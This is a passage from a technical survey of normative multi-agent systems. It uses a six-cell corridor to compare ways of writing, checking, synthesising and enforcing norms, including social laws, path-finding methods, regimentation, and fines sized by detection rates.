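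Such norms cause trouble for any language that only divides runs into compliant and violating. An agent that enters wrongly has broken the ban whether it then backs out or stays. If both runs get the same label, the label doesn't show that only the first agent obeyed the instruction to back out. Sergot acknowledges this weakness in dividing everything into green and red. It matters less when the repair comes after the violation, because (C+)++ can colour the two steps separately, with entering red and backing out green.

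Temporal logic can distinguish three classes of run. Let "wrong" mean that the agent has just entered against an oncoming agent:

- Fully compliant: □¬wrong
- Repaired: ◇wrong ∧ □(wrong → ◇outside)
- Violating: ◇(wrong ∧ ¬◇outside)

Alechina, Dastani and Logan assign every run to exactly one class, and they use this method to answer an objection that temporal logic cannot express real-life norms. The critic's example was a privacy law that bans collecting personal data without a court's authorisation but excuses the offence if the collector destroys the data unread. The law also bans collecting medical data unless collecting personal data is permitted. The critic's translation into linear temporal logic accepted a run in which someone collected medical data illegally. Alechina, Dastani and Logan trace the error to formulas that treated "permitted" as "will eventually happen", and their own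 translation classifies the run as a violation. Their reply seems right, although it shows only that a careful translator can avoid this error. As they note, "eventually" is also too lenient a requirement for destroying the data, and a usable norm would set a time limit.

### Detecting conflicts

The simplest conflict arises when one norm obliges an agent to perform an action and another forbids it. A program can detect this before a run by searching the possible states for one in which both norms are in force. During a run, a single if-then rule that matches both norms is enough to detect it.

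Other conflicts depend on facts about the world. One example comes from BOID, an agent design that ranks beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. An agent going to a conference must book a cheap room and must book one near the venue. These obligations conflict only if the agent believes that no room near the venue is cheap. Deadlines can clash in the same way if an agent has time for only one of two tasks.

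Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that searching for logical contradictions is not enough to find conflicts between norms. They ask whether a ban on crossing red lights conflicts with a norm that repeats the ban but lets a driver make up for a violation by paying a fine. The answer depends on whether the fine is a punishment or a price, which the wording may leave open. At the time, several tools could detect conflicts before a run, some by reusing model checkers built for software, but their developers had tested them only on small cases.

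### Three ways of resolving a conflict

García-Camino and colleagues let the designer decide what happens when an agent attempts an action that is both obligatory and forbidden. By default, the prohibition prevails and the system ignores the attempt. The designer can instead add a rule that makes the obligation prevail, or one that raises an exception for the institution to handle.

A general principle would save the designer from deciding case by case. Three common ones have counterparts in law: the norm with the higher rank wins, the more specific norm wins, or the later norm wins. The following example tests them on two norms:

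- Entry ban: no agent may enter the corridor while an oncoming agent is inside.
- Repair duty: a repair robot must enter the corridor when an oncoming agent has broken down inside.

An agent heading west breaks down in cell 3 while another agent, ahead of it in cell 2, is still walking west. A repair robot in the west room can tell which of the two has broken down. The robot should wait until the walking agent has come out and then go in, but both norms are in force the whole time.

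| Principle | While the other agent is walking out | Once only the broken-down agent is left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, ban first | waits | waits forever (bad) |
| Fixed priority, duty first | enters and blocks the way (bad) | enters |
| More specific norm wins | enters and blocks the way (bad) | enters |
| Later norm wins, duty issued later | enters and blocks the way (bad) | enters |
| Later norm wins, ban reissued later | waits | waits forever (bad) |

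The repair duty is the more specific norm because the entry ban also covers every case the duty covers. Specificity often gives no answer, since two norms can overlap without either containing the other. Choosing the later norm can change the result for no good reason. If the building's owner reissues the entry ban to correct a spelling mistake, the ban becomes the later norm and repairs stop.

None of the principles gives the right result at both moments, because the norms' rank, scope and date do not change when the walking agent leaves. An explicit permission solves the problem: "A repair robot may enter if every oncoming agent inside has broken down." If the permission is an exception to the ban, and the ban otherwise outranks the duty, the robot waits and then enters. A general principle is therefore useful as a default for unforeseen conflicts, but conflicts that a search finds in advance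 should each have their own exception. The agent can also compare how serious each violation would be, as some planners do.

### What a written norm makes possible

Once the obligation to leave the corridor is written as an explicit statement, a monitor can report the agent that keeps stepping between cells 1 and 2. The monitor needs only the norm and the agent's movements, so it works equally well on robots whose owner keeps their code secret.

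Checks made before a run also need a written norm. Craven's software could find the faults in the first two sets of rules for the four rooms only because the norm defined which states were red. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe another check that applies the norms and their sanctions to a model of the system, then tests whether the system reaches its objective. For the corridor, this check would test whether everyone still gets through when violations carry a fine.

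Norms can also change while the system runs. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) proposes a component that decides whether and how to revise the norms by comparing data on violations with data on whether the system meets its objectives. If agents in a busy corridor often missed the deadline by taking 25 steps, but all got through without colliding, the component might extend the deadline to 30. If they met the deadline but still collided, the norms would need a different change.

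Revising a norm changes what the monitor reports, but it affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent reads the norm, or if the system blocks or punishes violations in a way the agent responds to.

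## When local rules fail the system as a whole

Suppose every agent in the corridor follows one rule: wait if another agent stands in the next cell, and otherwise walk on. Two agents that enter from opposite ends in the same step meet in cells 3 and 4, and each waits for the other until the simulation ends. This is a deadlock, in which each agent waits for something that only another waiting agent can do.

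One repair is to make agents heading east give way by waiting in their room. Another is to make them back out if they meet someone inside. Each repair depends on information that an agent with a view of three cells may not have:

| Rule for agents heading east | What the agent needs to know | When the rule still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the room if an oncoming agent is in sight | Whether anyone is in the corridor or about to enter it | The oncoming agent is in cells 4 to 6, or enters in the same step |
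| Back out after meeting an oncoming agent | What is behind it | Another agent has followed it in |
| Back out, with any followers backing out too | Whether the agent ahead is reversing | The west room is full |

The waiting rule could still fail even if every agent could see all six cells. Two agents that entered in the same step would both have found the corridor empty, and once they met inside, waiting would not help because there is no room to pass.

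Local rules can prevent the collision with a follower. Followers move forward only when the next two cells are free, remember where the agent ahead was, and step back if that agent has moved back. The whole line can then reverse without a collision. But the agents now need memory, and the wider gaps let fewer of them through. If the west room has filled up in the meantime, the last agent in the line has nowhere to go.

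Giving way can also fail without anyone getting stuck in the corridor. If agents keep coming from the east, an agent in the west room always has one in sight and never enters.

### Compliant agents in an unacceptable state

Sergot (2008), in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems*, distinguishes system norms from agent-specific norms. System norms express which behaviour of the whole system the designer considers acceptable. A programmer builds agent-specific norms into a single agent to guide it. Craven and Sergot's language nC+ makes the same distinction.

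In the corridor, "wait if another agent stands in the next cell" is an agent-specific norm, and "no two agents block each other" is a system norm. In the deadlock, both agents follow the agent-specific norm but block each other, which violates the system norm. An agent can also break the agent-specific norm without violating the system norm, for example by stepping into a cell just as its occupant leaves.

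Fining agents for violations cannot end the deadlock, because no agent has broken a rule. A monitor that compares each agent with its own rule would find no violations, so the designer has to write down the system norm and check it separately. If that check fails, the designer can either choose better rules for the agents or add a component that has access to more information than they do.

### Choosing better rules in advance

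Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in every state where condition φ holds. The designer also names focal states that agents must always be able to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it from s₁ to s₂, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

For the corridor, the focal states are being in the west room and being in the east room. The waiting rule is not useful, because some executions end in deadlock. A ban on entering is not useful either, because no legal plan reaches the other room. A timetable would work:

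- In every cycle of 20 steps, agents may enter from the west only in steps 1 to 4 and from the east only in steps 11 to 14.
- Agents queue at each mouth and enter one at a time.
- Once inside, they keep walking.

An agent that enters from the west in step 4 reaches the east room in step 10, so the corridor is always empty when the direction changes. The agents don't need to see, but they need a shared clock, and one breakdown ruins the schedule. An agent that reaches the west mouth in time for step 5 also has to wait 16 steps, even if it is alone in the building.

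Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for robots on a grid of n × n cells show a similar trade-off. Their simplest law, for robots that cannot sense one another, keeps all the robots moving along a single loop that passes through every cell. The robots never collide, but one may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent cell.

Their more flexible law assumes that robots can sense others in neighbouring cells. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that familiar rules, such as giving way to a robot from the right, quickly lead to deadlock. They instead lay a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the cells. Robots move right in its odd rows and left in its even rows, down in odd columns and up in even ones. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and a robot on a column wins a tie. Inside the blocks between the lanes, robots follow a prescribed route with compulsory waits. If the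 number of robots is at most on the order of √n, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes

t + 2n + o(n)

steps, where o(n) stands for a term that becomes negligible next to n on large grids. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. In return, nobody collides, and each robot still chooses its own destinations and route.

One-way lanes need a second lane for the return trip. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) presents an algorithm that produces useful laws for grids with arbitrary obstacles, provided the grid is 2-connected, meaning that removing any single cell leaves all the others connected. Removing cell 3 of the corridor separates the two rooms, so the algorithm's guarantee does not cover this layout.

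### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known algorithm finds a useful one quickly in every case. The difficulty in the proof is that an action succeeds only if the law forbids a competing action, which the agent may need elsewhere in its plan.

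Limiting the number of transitions from each state to the order of log n does not make the problem easier by itself. Computing time becomes polynomial in n if three further conditions hold together:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
- Between any two focal states, some legal plan always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Between any two focal states, some legal plan takes at most on the order of log n / log log n steps.

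Without any one of them, the problem is NP-complete again. The corridor has only two focal states, but an agent that may have to queue for an unknown time does not always pass through the same states. The problem is also tractable for agents whose state divides into a few nearly independent components, such as a robot's position, orientation and arm. The general result is less discouraging because a designer computes a law once and agents then use it for the whole run.

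Some aims require a law that depends on more than the current state. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two customers keep ordering the same item from a producer that can supply only one at a time. When both have an open order, a fixed law can either exclude a particular customer or leave the choice to the producer. An excluded customer never gets the item, and a producer free to choose may pick the same customer every time. The solution is a law with memory, such as a counter that cycles through the customers or a queue of orders. The corridor's timetable also alternates turns, using the clock as its memory.

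Allowing a law to use memory makes it much harder to find. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem goes from NP-complete to EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The law itself may need exponentially many memory states.

### Making rules from observed collisions

A designer does not have to foresee every conflict if a program can watch the agents and add norms as problems occur. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a program for simulated traffic. Its basic version works as follows:

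1. When two cars collide, the program picks one of them to blame.
2. It looks up what that car could see one step earlier and what it did.
3. It forbids all cars to do the same thing in the same situation.
4. It scores each norm by whether obeying it avoids collisions and breaking it causes them, and drops norms that score badly.

If a car runs into the back of a traffic jam and the program selects the stationary car as the one at fault in step 1, it may forbid cars to stand still in a jam. To avoid such rules, the program keeps a record of past collisions and reuses the choices that worked in similar cases.

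Morales tested the program on a junction in a grid of 21 × 21 cells. Three cars entered in every step, which kept between 41% and 48% of the cells full and made collisions likely. Each car saw the three cells in front of it and could go or stop. With six possible contents per cell, the program could generate 6³ = 216 norms and choose among more than 10⁶⁵ sets of norms. The cars ignored the norms in 10% of their decisions.

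In a typical run, the first collision happened in step 12 and the program wrote its last norm in step 309. It then had 16 norms, and for the next 5,000 steps cars that obeyed them caused no collisions. Over 100 runs, the program produced only seven different sets of norms, and 81 of the runs ended with one of the same two sets.

The resulting norms were stricter than they needed to be. Some made cars give way to cars on their left and others to cars on their right, although either kind alone would have been enough. Because the program scored each norm separately, it could not detect that one made another unnecessary. Morales developed a later version, LION, to leave cars as much freedom as possible.

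The corridor would expose a different weakness. The program reacts only to states the designer has listed as conflicts. If the list contains only collisions, two agents that wait face to face count as a success. The designer would have to add deadlock to the list. Even then, a ban on going forward would not make either agent back out, and all 16 traffic norms were bans of this kind.

### Laws for agents that plan

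If agents choose their actions by planning, a program can test a law without running the simulation. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) translates the test into an ordinary planning problem. The law should let each agent plan as if it were alone. The test first checks that every agent can reach its goal under the law. A planning program then searches for an order of events in which the agents' separate plans interfere. The law is robust if no such order exists, and any order the program finds gives the designer a counterexample.

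*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses this test to search for a law. The search starts with no restrictions and adds one forbidden action at a time. With |A| actions there are 2^|A| possible laws, so the search must skip most of them. Any robust law must forbid at least one action in each counterexample, since otherwise the same failure could happen again. In a system with 800 actions, a counterexample of 30 actions cuts the options for the next ban from 800 to 30. The search also abandons any law that makes a goal unreachable, because more bans cannot make it reachable again. It finds a robust law of this kind if there is one.

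For the corridor, Nir and colleagues' search would find that no law works, because it considers only outright bans on actions. Each agent needs every step from one end to the other, so a law cannot forbid any of them, and two agents free to take those steps can always meet in the middle. The corridor needs a conditional restriction, such as "wait until the corridor is clear", which the law of Karpas and colleagues can contain.

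*Automated Norm Synthesis in Planning Environments* (Christelis, 2011) presents a method for synthesizing norms without listing every state of the system. The method starts from a description of the unwanted states and searches only around them, using general descriptions that each cover many states. It does not need to know the agents' goals in advance. In Christelis's tests, it handled systems too large for a competing method based on model checking, although it allowed fewer ways of describing unwanted states.

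All of these methods assume that the outcome of each action is certain. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to actions whose results depend on chance. Let Eᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect if it follows its best plan while the others do nothing. A system is α-robust if every agent still gets at least α · Eᵢ when all of them carry out such plans together. Under a very low speed limit, for example, cars hardly interfere with each other, so α is high, but Eᵢ is low because every car is slow. The designer can compare laws by the product α · Eᵢ. A law with α = 0.95 and Eᵢ = 40 guarantees a reward of 38, so it is better than a law with α = 0.5 and Eᵢ = 60, which guarantees 30.

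Planning is simpler when each agent plans alone. With ten agents and five possible actions each, an agent considers five options per step instead of 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations. Fernandez and colleagues have so far tested their method only on toy problems.

### Handing the problem to a controller

A controller, to which Bennett left the interactions that directives could not handle, repeats a cycle:

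1. It collects the positions and goals of the agents involved.
2. It plans a series of moves without collisions.
3. It sends each agent its next move or moves.
4. It compares the new positions with the expected ones and plans again if they differ.

Take the case in which backing out led to a collision. After step 3, a leader stands in cell 3 and a follower in cell 1, both heading east, while an agent heading west stands in cell 5. A controller could order either side to back out. The table shows when each agent would reach its destination:

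| Who backs out | Leader | Follower | Agent heading west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | step 15 | step 16 | step 8 |
| Agent heading west | step 7 | step 9 | step 16 |

Both plans avoid the collision and finish in step 16, but the agents' arrival times add up to 39 in the first plan and 32 in the second. The norm that agents heading east give way leads to the first, slower plan. A controller can see that the agent heading west is alone and only two steps from its room, but neither the leader nor the follower can know this.

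This knowledge takes more computation to use as the number of agents grows. Suppose each room has seven cells, so the rooms and corridor have 20 in total. Four agents can stand in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 different arrangements, and eight agents in about 5.1 billion. On an open grid, where an agent can move in four directions or wait, four agents have up to 625 joint moves per step and eight have up to 390,625. Good search programs examine only a small part of these possibilities, but the growth is still a strong reason to give a controller as few agents as possible. Three agents inside the corridor's six cells, for example, have only 120 arrangements.

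A controller also depends on messages, which take time to arrive. If a position report takes one step and an order takes another, two agents that enter the corridor together are already face to face by the time they receive an instruction. With one more step of delay they would collide unless a local rule stopped them, so it makes sense to keep the waiting rule even where a controller is in charge. The rule also limits the damage if the controller breaks down, because agents that fall back on waiting may deadlock but do not collide. Nir and colleagues name congestion at the central site and the whole system's vulnerability to that site's failure as the main weaknesses of central control.

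### Evidence from multi-agent path finding

Researchers in multi-agent path finding study larger versions of the corridor problem. Many agents move on a grid or a network, each with its own destination, and the same moves count as collisions. In the "lifelong" version, an agent gets a new destination whenever it reaches its current one, as in a warehouse. The usual measure is throughput, the average number of destinations reached per step.

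*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) describes PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), a widely used method that plans one step at a time. Agents choose their moves in order of priority. If an agent wants a cell occupied by a lower-priority agent, the occupant temporarily inherits the higher priority and has to move. If a third agent blocks the occupant, the priority passes to that agent too. In the corridor, this would make the follower back out, which the directives could not do.

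PIBT has limits that matter in narrow passages. According to *A Scalable Post-Processing Pipeline for Large-Scale Free-Space Multi-Agent Path Planning with PiBT* (2025), the proof that PIBT completes pickup-and-delivery tasks applies to bi-connected networks, so it again excludes the corridor. The chain of priorities also breaks if robots must turn on the spot before moving, because a robot due to leave its cell may still be there one step later. In *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025), agents plan several actions at a time instead of one, and this version outperformed plain PIBT on every map in a test with turning robots.

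Central search methods that look further ahead can find better routes, and some guarantee the best possible solution. But according to *GuardPIBT* (2026), they need much more computation as agents and conflicts multiply. PIBT stays fast but performs poorly in dense traffic and when congestion is distant.

Traffic guidance steers agents away from places where congestion is likely and leaves individual moves to a method such as PIBT. It can be as simple as a traffic law. *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments* (2025) compares its method with a rule under which agents prefer to move up in odd columns and down in even ones, and right in odd rows and left in even ones, much like Shoham and Tennenholtz's lanes. The paper's method computes routes that avoid crowded areas, and it outperformed the alternatives in dense traffic where other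 routes were available. *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (2026) uses an optimisation program to choose one-way directions.

*Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) combines all three approaches. Its planner, LLLG, first sketches for each agent a short path that avoids predicted crowds nearby. PIBT then uses these paths to propose moves, and a central search assembles the moves into a plan for the next few steps. RHCR, a leading central method, plans ten steps ahead and resolves conflicts by repeated search. With 800 agents, LLLG achieved higher throughput than RHCR on three maps in about a tenth of the computing time. On a map with bottlenecks, its throughput was 81% higher and its computing time 96% lower.

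In a large warehouse, RHCR could not keep up with 2,000 agents. LLLG handled 10,000 in less than a second per step, with about 30% more throughput than PIBT alone. These results support a mixture of methods over either extreme. They do not show that agents with limited sight can manage by themselves, because in all these methods the planning program has access to every agent's position, and "local" refers to how far ahead it plans.

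LLLG also had trouble with long corridors. On one large warehouse map, a version of PIBT with guidance based on the whole map did particularly well. Arita and Okumura suspect that LLLG's 20-step sketches were too short for the map's one-cell-wide corridors, where agents have to allow for oncoming traffic that is still out of range. The agent that sees only three cells of a six-cell corridor has the same problem. *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes a way to feed map-wide routes into the local sketches, which might help.

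A single corridor could be managed without a map-wide planner, using a traffic light at each end and a counter for the agents inside. Only one side has a green light at a time. After a set period, that side turns red, and the other turns green once the counter reaches zero. This requires no data on agents' positions or destinations, and neither side can block the other indefinitely. However, it works only if agents stop at red, which those in a hurry may not do.

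## Preventing violations and punishing them

If agents ignore a red light at the corridor, a designer can install a barrier that closes on red, or install a camera and fine the agents it catches. The barrier is regimentation, which makes the violation impossible, and the fine is a sanction, which is imposed after a violation. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with introducing this distinction to the study of multi-agent systems.

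### Cases near the line

A locked door regiments only agents that have no key and cannot force the lock. A simulation can make a locked door impassable, but a heavy robot might push through a real barrier and dent its bumper. Such a barrier fits neither definition, since the violation is possible but the robot is damaged whether or not anybody detects it. The barrier works by making the violation less worthwhile.

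The second case is a message that the platform refuses to deliver. Suppose an agent radios a reservation for the corridor when another agent has already reserved it, and the platform discards the message. If the norm forbids holding a second reservation, the platform has regimented the norm. If the norm forbids asking for one, the agent has already broken it, and the platform could fine the agent for trying. Noriega and colleagues give a similar pair of examples from banking. A bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the balance is a number in its own computer, but it can only discourage a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

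A fine that no agent could pay is still a sanction, because agents remain able to take the forbidden action. Whether they ever take it depends on how they reason. Some simulated drivers never choose a violation if the fine exceeds their budget, so a fine that large has the same effect on them as making the violation impossible. An agent that owns 10 points might instead reason that it can lose only those 10 to a fine of 1,000.

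### Whether an unbreakable constraint is a norm

Noriega and colleagues argue that a constraint no agent could violate would be more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. The 2006 definition of normative systems supports this view.

A designer can reply that this is a poor reason to leave a safety rule breakable. A fine does not repair two robots that have collided, and deterrence will fail with some agents because they gain a lot from a violation, do not know the rule or have a fault. The reply is sound, but it doesn't contradict the argument, because Noriega and colleagues are describing what a norm is for the agent, while the designer is choosing how to implement a requirement. "No collisions" remains a requirement on the system even if the agents have no choice about meeting it.

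However, regimentation works only if the designer controls the action, which is often not the case. As Noriega and colleagues point out, nobody can prevent an online seller from failing to ship the goods. A barrier also enforces its condition in situations where it shouldn't. If an agent breaks down in the corridor while the light is red, the barrier keeps the repair robot out. With a fine, the robot could go in and pay, or the owner could waive the payment. The same trade-off arises with shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions by learning agents. It seems reasonable to regiment a rule when the harm is irreversible and the designer can state the exceptions in advance, and to use sanctions when useful violations are likely.

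### Platforms that pass on only admissible messages

Electronic institutions apply regimentation to conversations. In an online auction, a bid is a message, so a platform that controls the messages controls most of what an agent can do there. One widely cited set of tools works as follows:

1. The designer specifies the institution in ISLANDER, a graphical language.
2. A platform called AMELI reads the specification and runs the institution.
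3. AMELI attaches a program called a governor to each agent, and all the agent's messages go through it.
4. The governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state and checks each message against the rules.
5. It forwards an admissible message, which may change the state of the institution. An inadmissible one has no effect.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a platform that can interpret any institution specification, so a designer does not have to build a new platform for each market. The governor does not need access to an agent's code.

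The drawback is that agents in such an institution cannot violate its norms. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, complained that most implementations of the time relied on constraints of this kind, which severely limited the agents' autonomy. A filter also can't enforce an obligation to act, such as the obligation to pay after winning an auction.

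Minsky and Ungureanu's law-governed interaction adds sanctions to the filter. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) describes how a separate program around each agent blocks illegal actions and can punish the agent for missing an obligation. These programs do not exchange information about violations, so in the corridor, one agent's program would receive no signal from the others that the passage was occupied.

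### Programs that detect violations and apply sanctions

2OPL, short for Organization Oriented Programming Language, places a program between the agents and their environment. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, present a simplified language of this type and use it to program a train station. The program lists the initial facts, the effects of each action, counts-as rules that mark certain states as violations, and sanction rules that attach consequences to them. When an agent attempts an action, the program:

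1. computes the state that the action would lead to;
2. applies the counts-as rules to find any violations in that state;
3. cancels the action if it finds a violation of a special type, written viol⊥;
4. otherwise carries out the action and applies the sanctions.

In the station, standing on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, with a fine of 10 euros. Being on the train without one counts as viol⊥. A passenger who arrives without a ticket might go through this sequence:

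| Attempted action | State it would lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the platform | On the platform, no ticket | Passenger enters, fine of 10 euros |
| Board the train | On the train, no ticket | Program cancels the action |
| Buy a ticket | On the platform, with a ticket | Violation ends, fine stands |
| Board the train | On the train, with a ticket | Passenger boards |

One language therefore covers both kinds of enforcement, and the designer can switch between them by editing one or two rules. Dastani and colleagues first describe the station with a higher fine for boarding without a ticket, then write a program that makes doing so impossible.

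The passengers do not need to know or understand the norms, but the program has to observe every action and determine its effects, which is easy in a simulation and much harder outside one. In the simplified language, "fined 10 euros" is either true or false, so the program cannot record that a passenger has received two such fines.

For the corridor, a designer could treat entering on red as an ordinary violation and two agents in one cell as viol⊥. The program would then cancel any step into an occupied cell, which would prevent collisions but not deadlock.

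### How large a fine must be

A fine deters only if the agent expects to lose more from it than the violation brings in. Let g be what an agent gains by entering on red instead of waiting, and s the fine. The monitor catches a violator with probability p and wrongly fines a compliant agent with probability q. If waiting without a fine has a value of zero, the two choices are worth on average:

- Comply: −qs
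- Violate: g − ps

A risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average, complies if −qs > g − ps, which rearranges to:

(p − q)s > g

Suppose the time saved by a violation is worth 4 points and the camera detects a quarter of violators. With a fine of 5 points, the amount for leaving the corridor late, a violator would lose only 1.25 points on average. If the camera never flags a compliant agent, the fine must exceed 4 / 0.25 = 16 points. If it wrongly flags 5% of compliant agents, the fine must exceed 4 / 0.20 = 20 points, and at 20% it must exceed 80. Once the false accusation rate reaches 25%, the same as the detection rate, no fine works, because compliance no longer makes a fine less likely.

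False accusations also penalize agents that behave well. With a fine of 20 points and q = 0.05, an agent that always waits loses one point per crossing on average. Improving the camera may therefore be better than raising the fine. If the camera caught half the violators with the same rate of false accusations, a fine of 9 points would be enough.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built by Fagundes and colleagues that weigh the expected value of complying with a norm against that of violating it, given the severity of the sanction and the chance of detection.

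The condition rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

| Assumption | What breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cares only about averages | It fears large losses, or likes to gamble | A smaller fine may be enough, or a larger one necessary |
| It knows the norm, the fine and the odds | It has not heard of the norm or thinks the camera is off | It does the sum with the wrong numbers |
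| It can pay | It owns less than the fine | Raising the fine further has no effect |
| All agents gain the same amount | One is in a great hurry | A fine that deters the rest does not deter that one |
| The odds of detection are fixed | Agents learn where the camera is | p falls |
| The fine stays with the agent | It leaves and returns under a new name | It never pays |
| Whoever pays can change the behaviour | A firm pays, but its robots run fixed code | Nothing changes until the firm rewrites the code |

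An agent with 10 points shows how much the third assumption matters. With p = 0.25 and q = 0, its expected loss is at most 2.5 points, less than the 4 it gains by violating the norm, so no fine deters it. The designer would have to raise the chance of detection above 40% or use a different sanction, such as a ban from the corridor.

Testerink compares an agent's change of name to swapping licence plates, and considers the problem rare with ordinary fines but more pressing in electronic markets. Some responses to a violation avoid this problem because they don't depend on the violator's identity. For instance, a road operator can temporarily close a lane, though this also inconveniences drivers who did nothing wrong.

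### Enforcement on simulated highways

Testerink's thesis is about enforcement where no single authority can observe and control everything. In one example, only vehicles with a permit may use a certain highway lane when traffic is dense. Roadside systems measure density and detect which vehicles are in the lane, another system stores the permits, and a third issues fines. The roadside systems have to check for a permit with the second system and report violations to the third. Separate systems can detect a violation, choose the sanction and apply it.

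Sharing information in this way takes time. In one of Testerink's designs, where monitors pass observations to one another, detecting a violation can take as many time steps as there are monitors. With ten monitors, an agent could enter the six-cell corridor on red and reach the other room before the system detected the violation.

Testerink tested norm-based control in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a road where a ramp joins a highway. SUMO's standard drivers always stop at red lights and give way, so Testerink had to build drivers that could break rules. A controller at the merge reads sensors and sends each vehicle a directive, such as a speed or a lane, with a fine attached. At every step, the driver scores each possible action by when the vehicle would arrive and how bad the fine would be. The fine counts for more as the time left to comply runs out.

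In a worked example, two drivers in a hurry travel at 20 m/s where the norm sets a limit of 10 m/s. They differ only in how much the fine matters to them, which Testerink sets at 20 for the poor driver and 0.2 for the affluent one. The poor driver slows to 10 m/s, and the affluent driver speeds up to 30 m/s.

The experiments compared pairs of scenarios. The figures are averages over 100 runs of one simulated hour each:

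| Comparison | Vehicles through per minute | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drivers / norm-aware drivers with a controller | 16.2 / 21.0 | 3.0 / 21.0 |
| Directives on speed / on speed and lane | 20.4 / 29.9 | 3.3 / 14.9 |
| Poor / affluent drivers, left lane reserved for emergencies | 20.5 / 20.9 | 13.0 / 14.4 |
| Two merges with separate / communicating controllers | 43.8 / 44.7 | 11.3 / 14.6 |

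In the third comparison, which bears most directly on deterrence, poor drivers never used the emergency lane, while affluent drivers received about 133 fines an hour, or roughly one driver in ten given the traffic. Both groups faced the same fine, so a single amount could not deter everyone. Testerink considers the differences in traffic flow here too small to support a conclusion.

In the fourth comparison, the controller at the second merge sent the first controller information about how busy the second ramp was. When that ramp was busy, the first controller ordered vehicles into the left lane early to make room. This is evidence that controllers with limited views benefit from sharing observations, but the gain came from better directives, not better punishment.

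The experiments do not show how much the fines contributed, because Testerink did not run the same directives without them. The first comparison also changed the drivers and the control system at the same time. The simulated ramp lacked the acceleration lane that would make merging easier on a real highway. Testerink presents the experiments as proofs of concept.

### Changing the fines during a run

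A designer who does not know what agents gain from a violation can start with a guess and adjust the fines as the system runs. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, automated this for cars on a simulated two-lane ring road. Their program repeats a cycle:

1. It records which norms the cars violate and whether traffic meets the road operator's objectives.
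2. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how probabilities depend on one another, learns how violations of each norm relate to the objectives in each situation.
3. If the objectives are not met often enough, a search strategy suggests more or fewer violations of each norm.
4. The program picks new fines that should produce this change, given an estimate of what the drivers are willing to pay.

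The two norms were a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The objectives were that laps not take too long and that few cars stand still. The program dealt with two situations, 40 cars with an obstacle on the road and 80 cars without one. Each norm could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 16 combinations per situation and 16² = 256 for both situations together.

The four types of driver ranged from cautious ones to rich ones who liked to drive fast and close to the car ahead. When three quarters of the drivers were rich, up to 84% had reason to violate a norm at a fine of 1 and 75% at a fine of 2, but none did at a fine of 3. The program could therefore always obtain full compliance by setting the maximum fine. The search was still worthwhile because full compliance is not always best for traffic, for example when a speed limit is too low. Regimentation would have ruled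 out solutions in which some drivers break a norm.

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 12 experiments with different mixtures of drivers and different limits, and tried six search strategies from all 256 starting points. In the easiest experiment, 96 combinations of fines were good enough, and every strategy found one after fewer than two revisions on average. In the hardest experiment, only 3 combinations were good enough. The best strategy, which estimates how far violations of all the norms must change together, needed about 12 revisions on average to find one, and the other five needed 21 to 52.

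The paper's comparison with random search overstates its strategies' advantage. It reports that a random search would try 98.8% of combinations on average in the hardest experiment, but that is the share of combinations that fail. Trying combinations in random order without repeats takes (256 + 1) / (3 + 1) ≈ 64 attempts on average, or 25% of the total. The best strategy tried about 5%, which is still a large improvement. In the easiest experiment, random search would need fewer than three attempts, which left little room for improvement.

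The program also had advantages that a real road operator would lack. It detected violations perfectly, so p was 1 and q was 0, and it had an accurate estimate of the drivers' preferences, which did not change during the run. A program that mistook compliant cars for violators would fine the wrong drivers and learn from false data. A later paper, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022), uses data from the running system to revise the norms themselves.

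### Who should sanction

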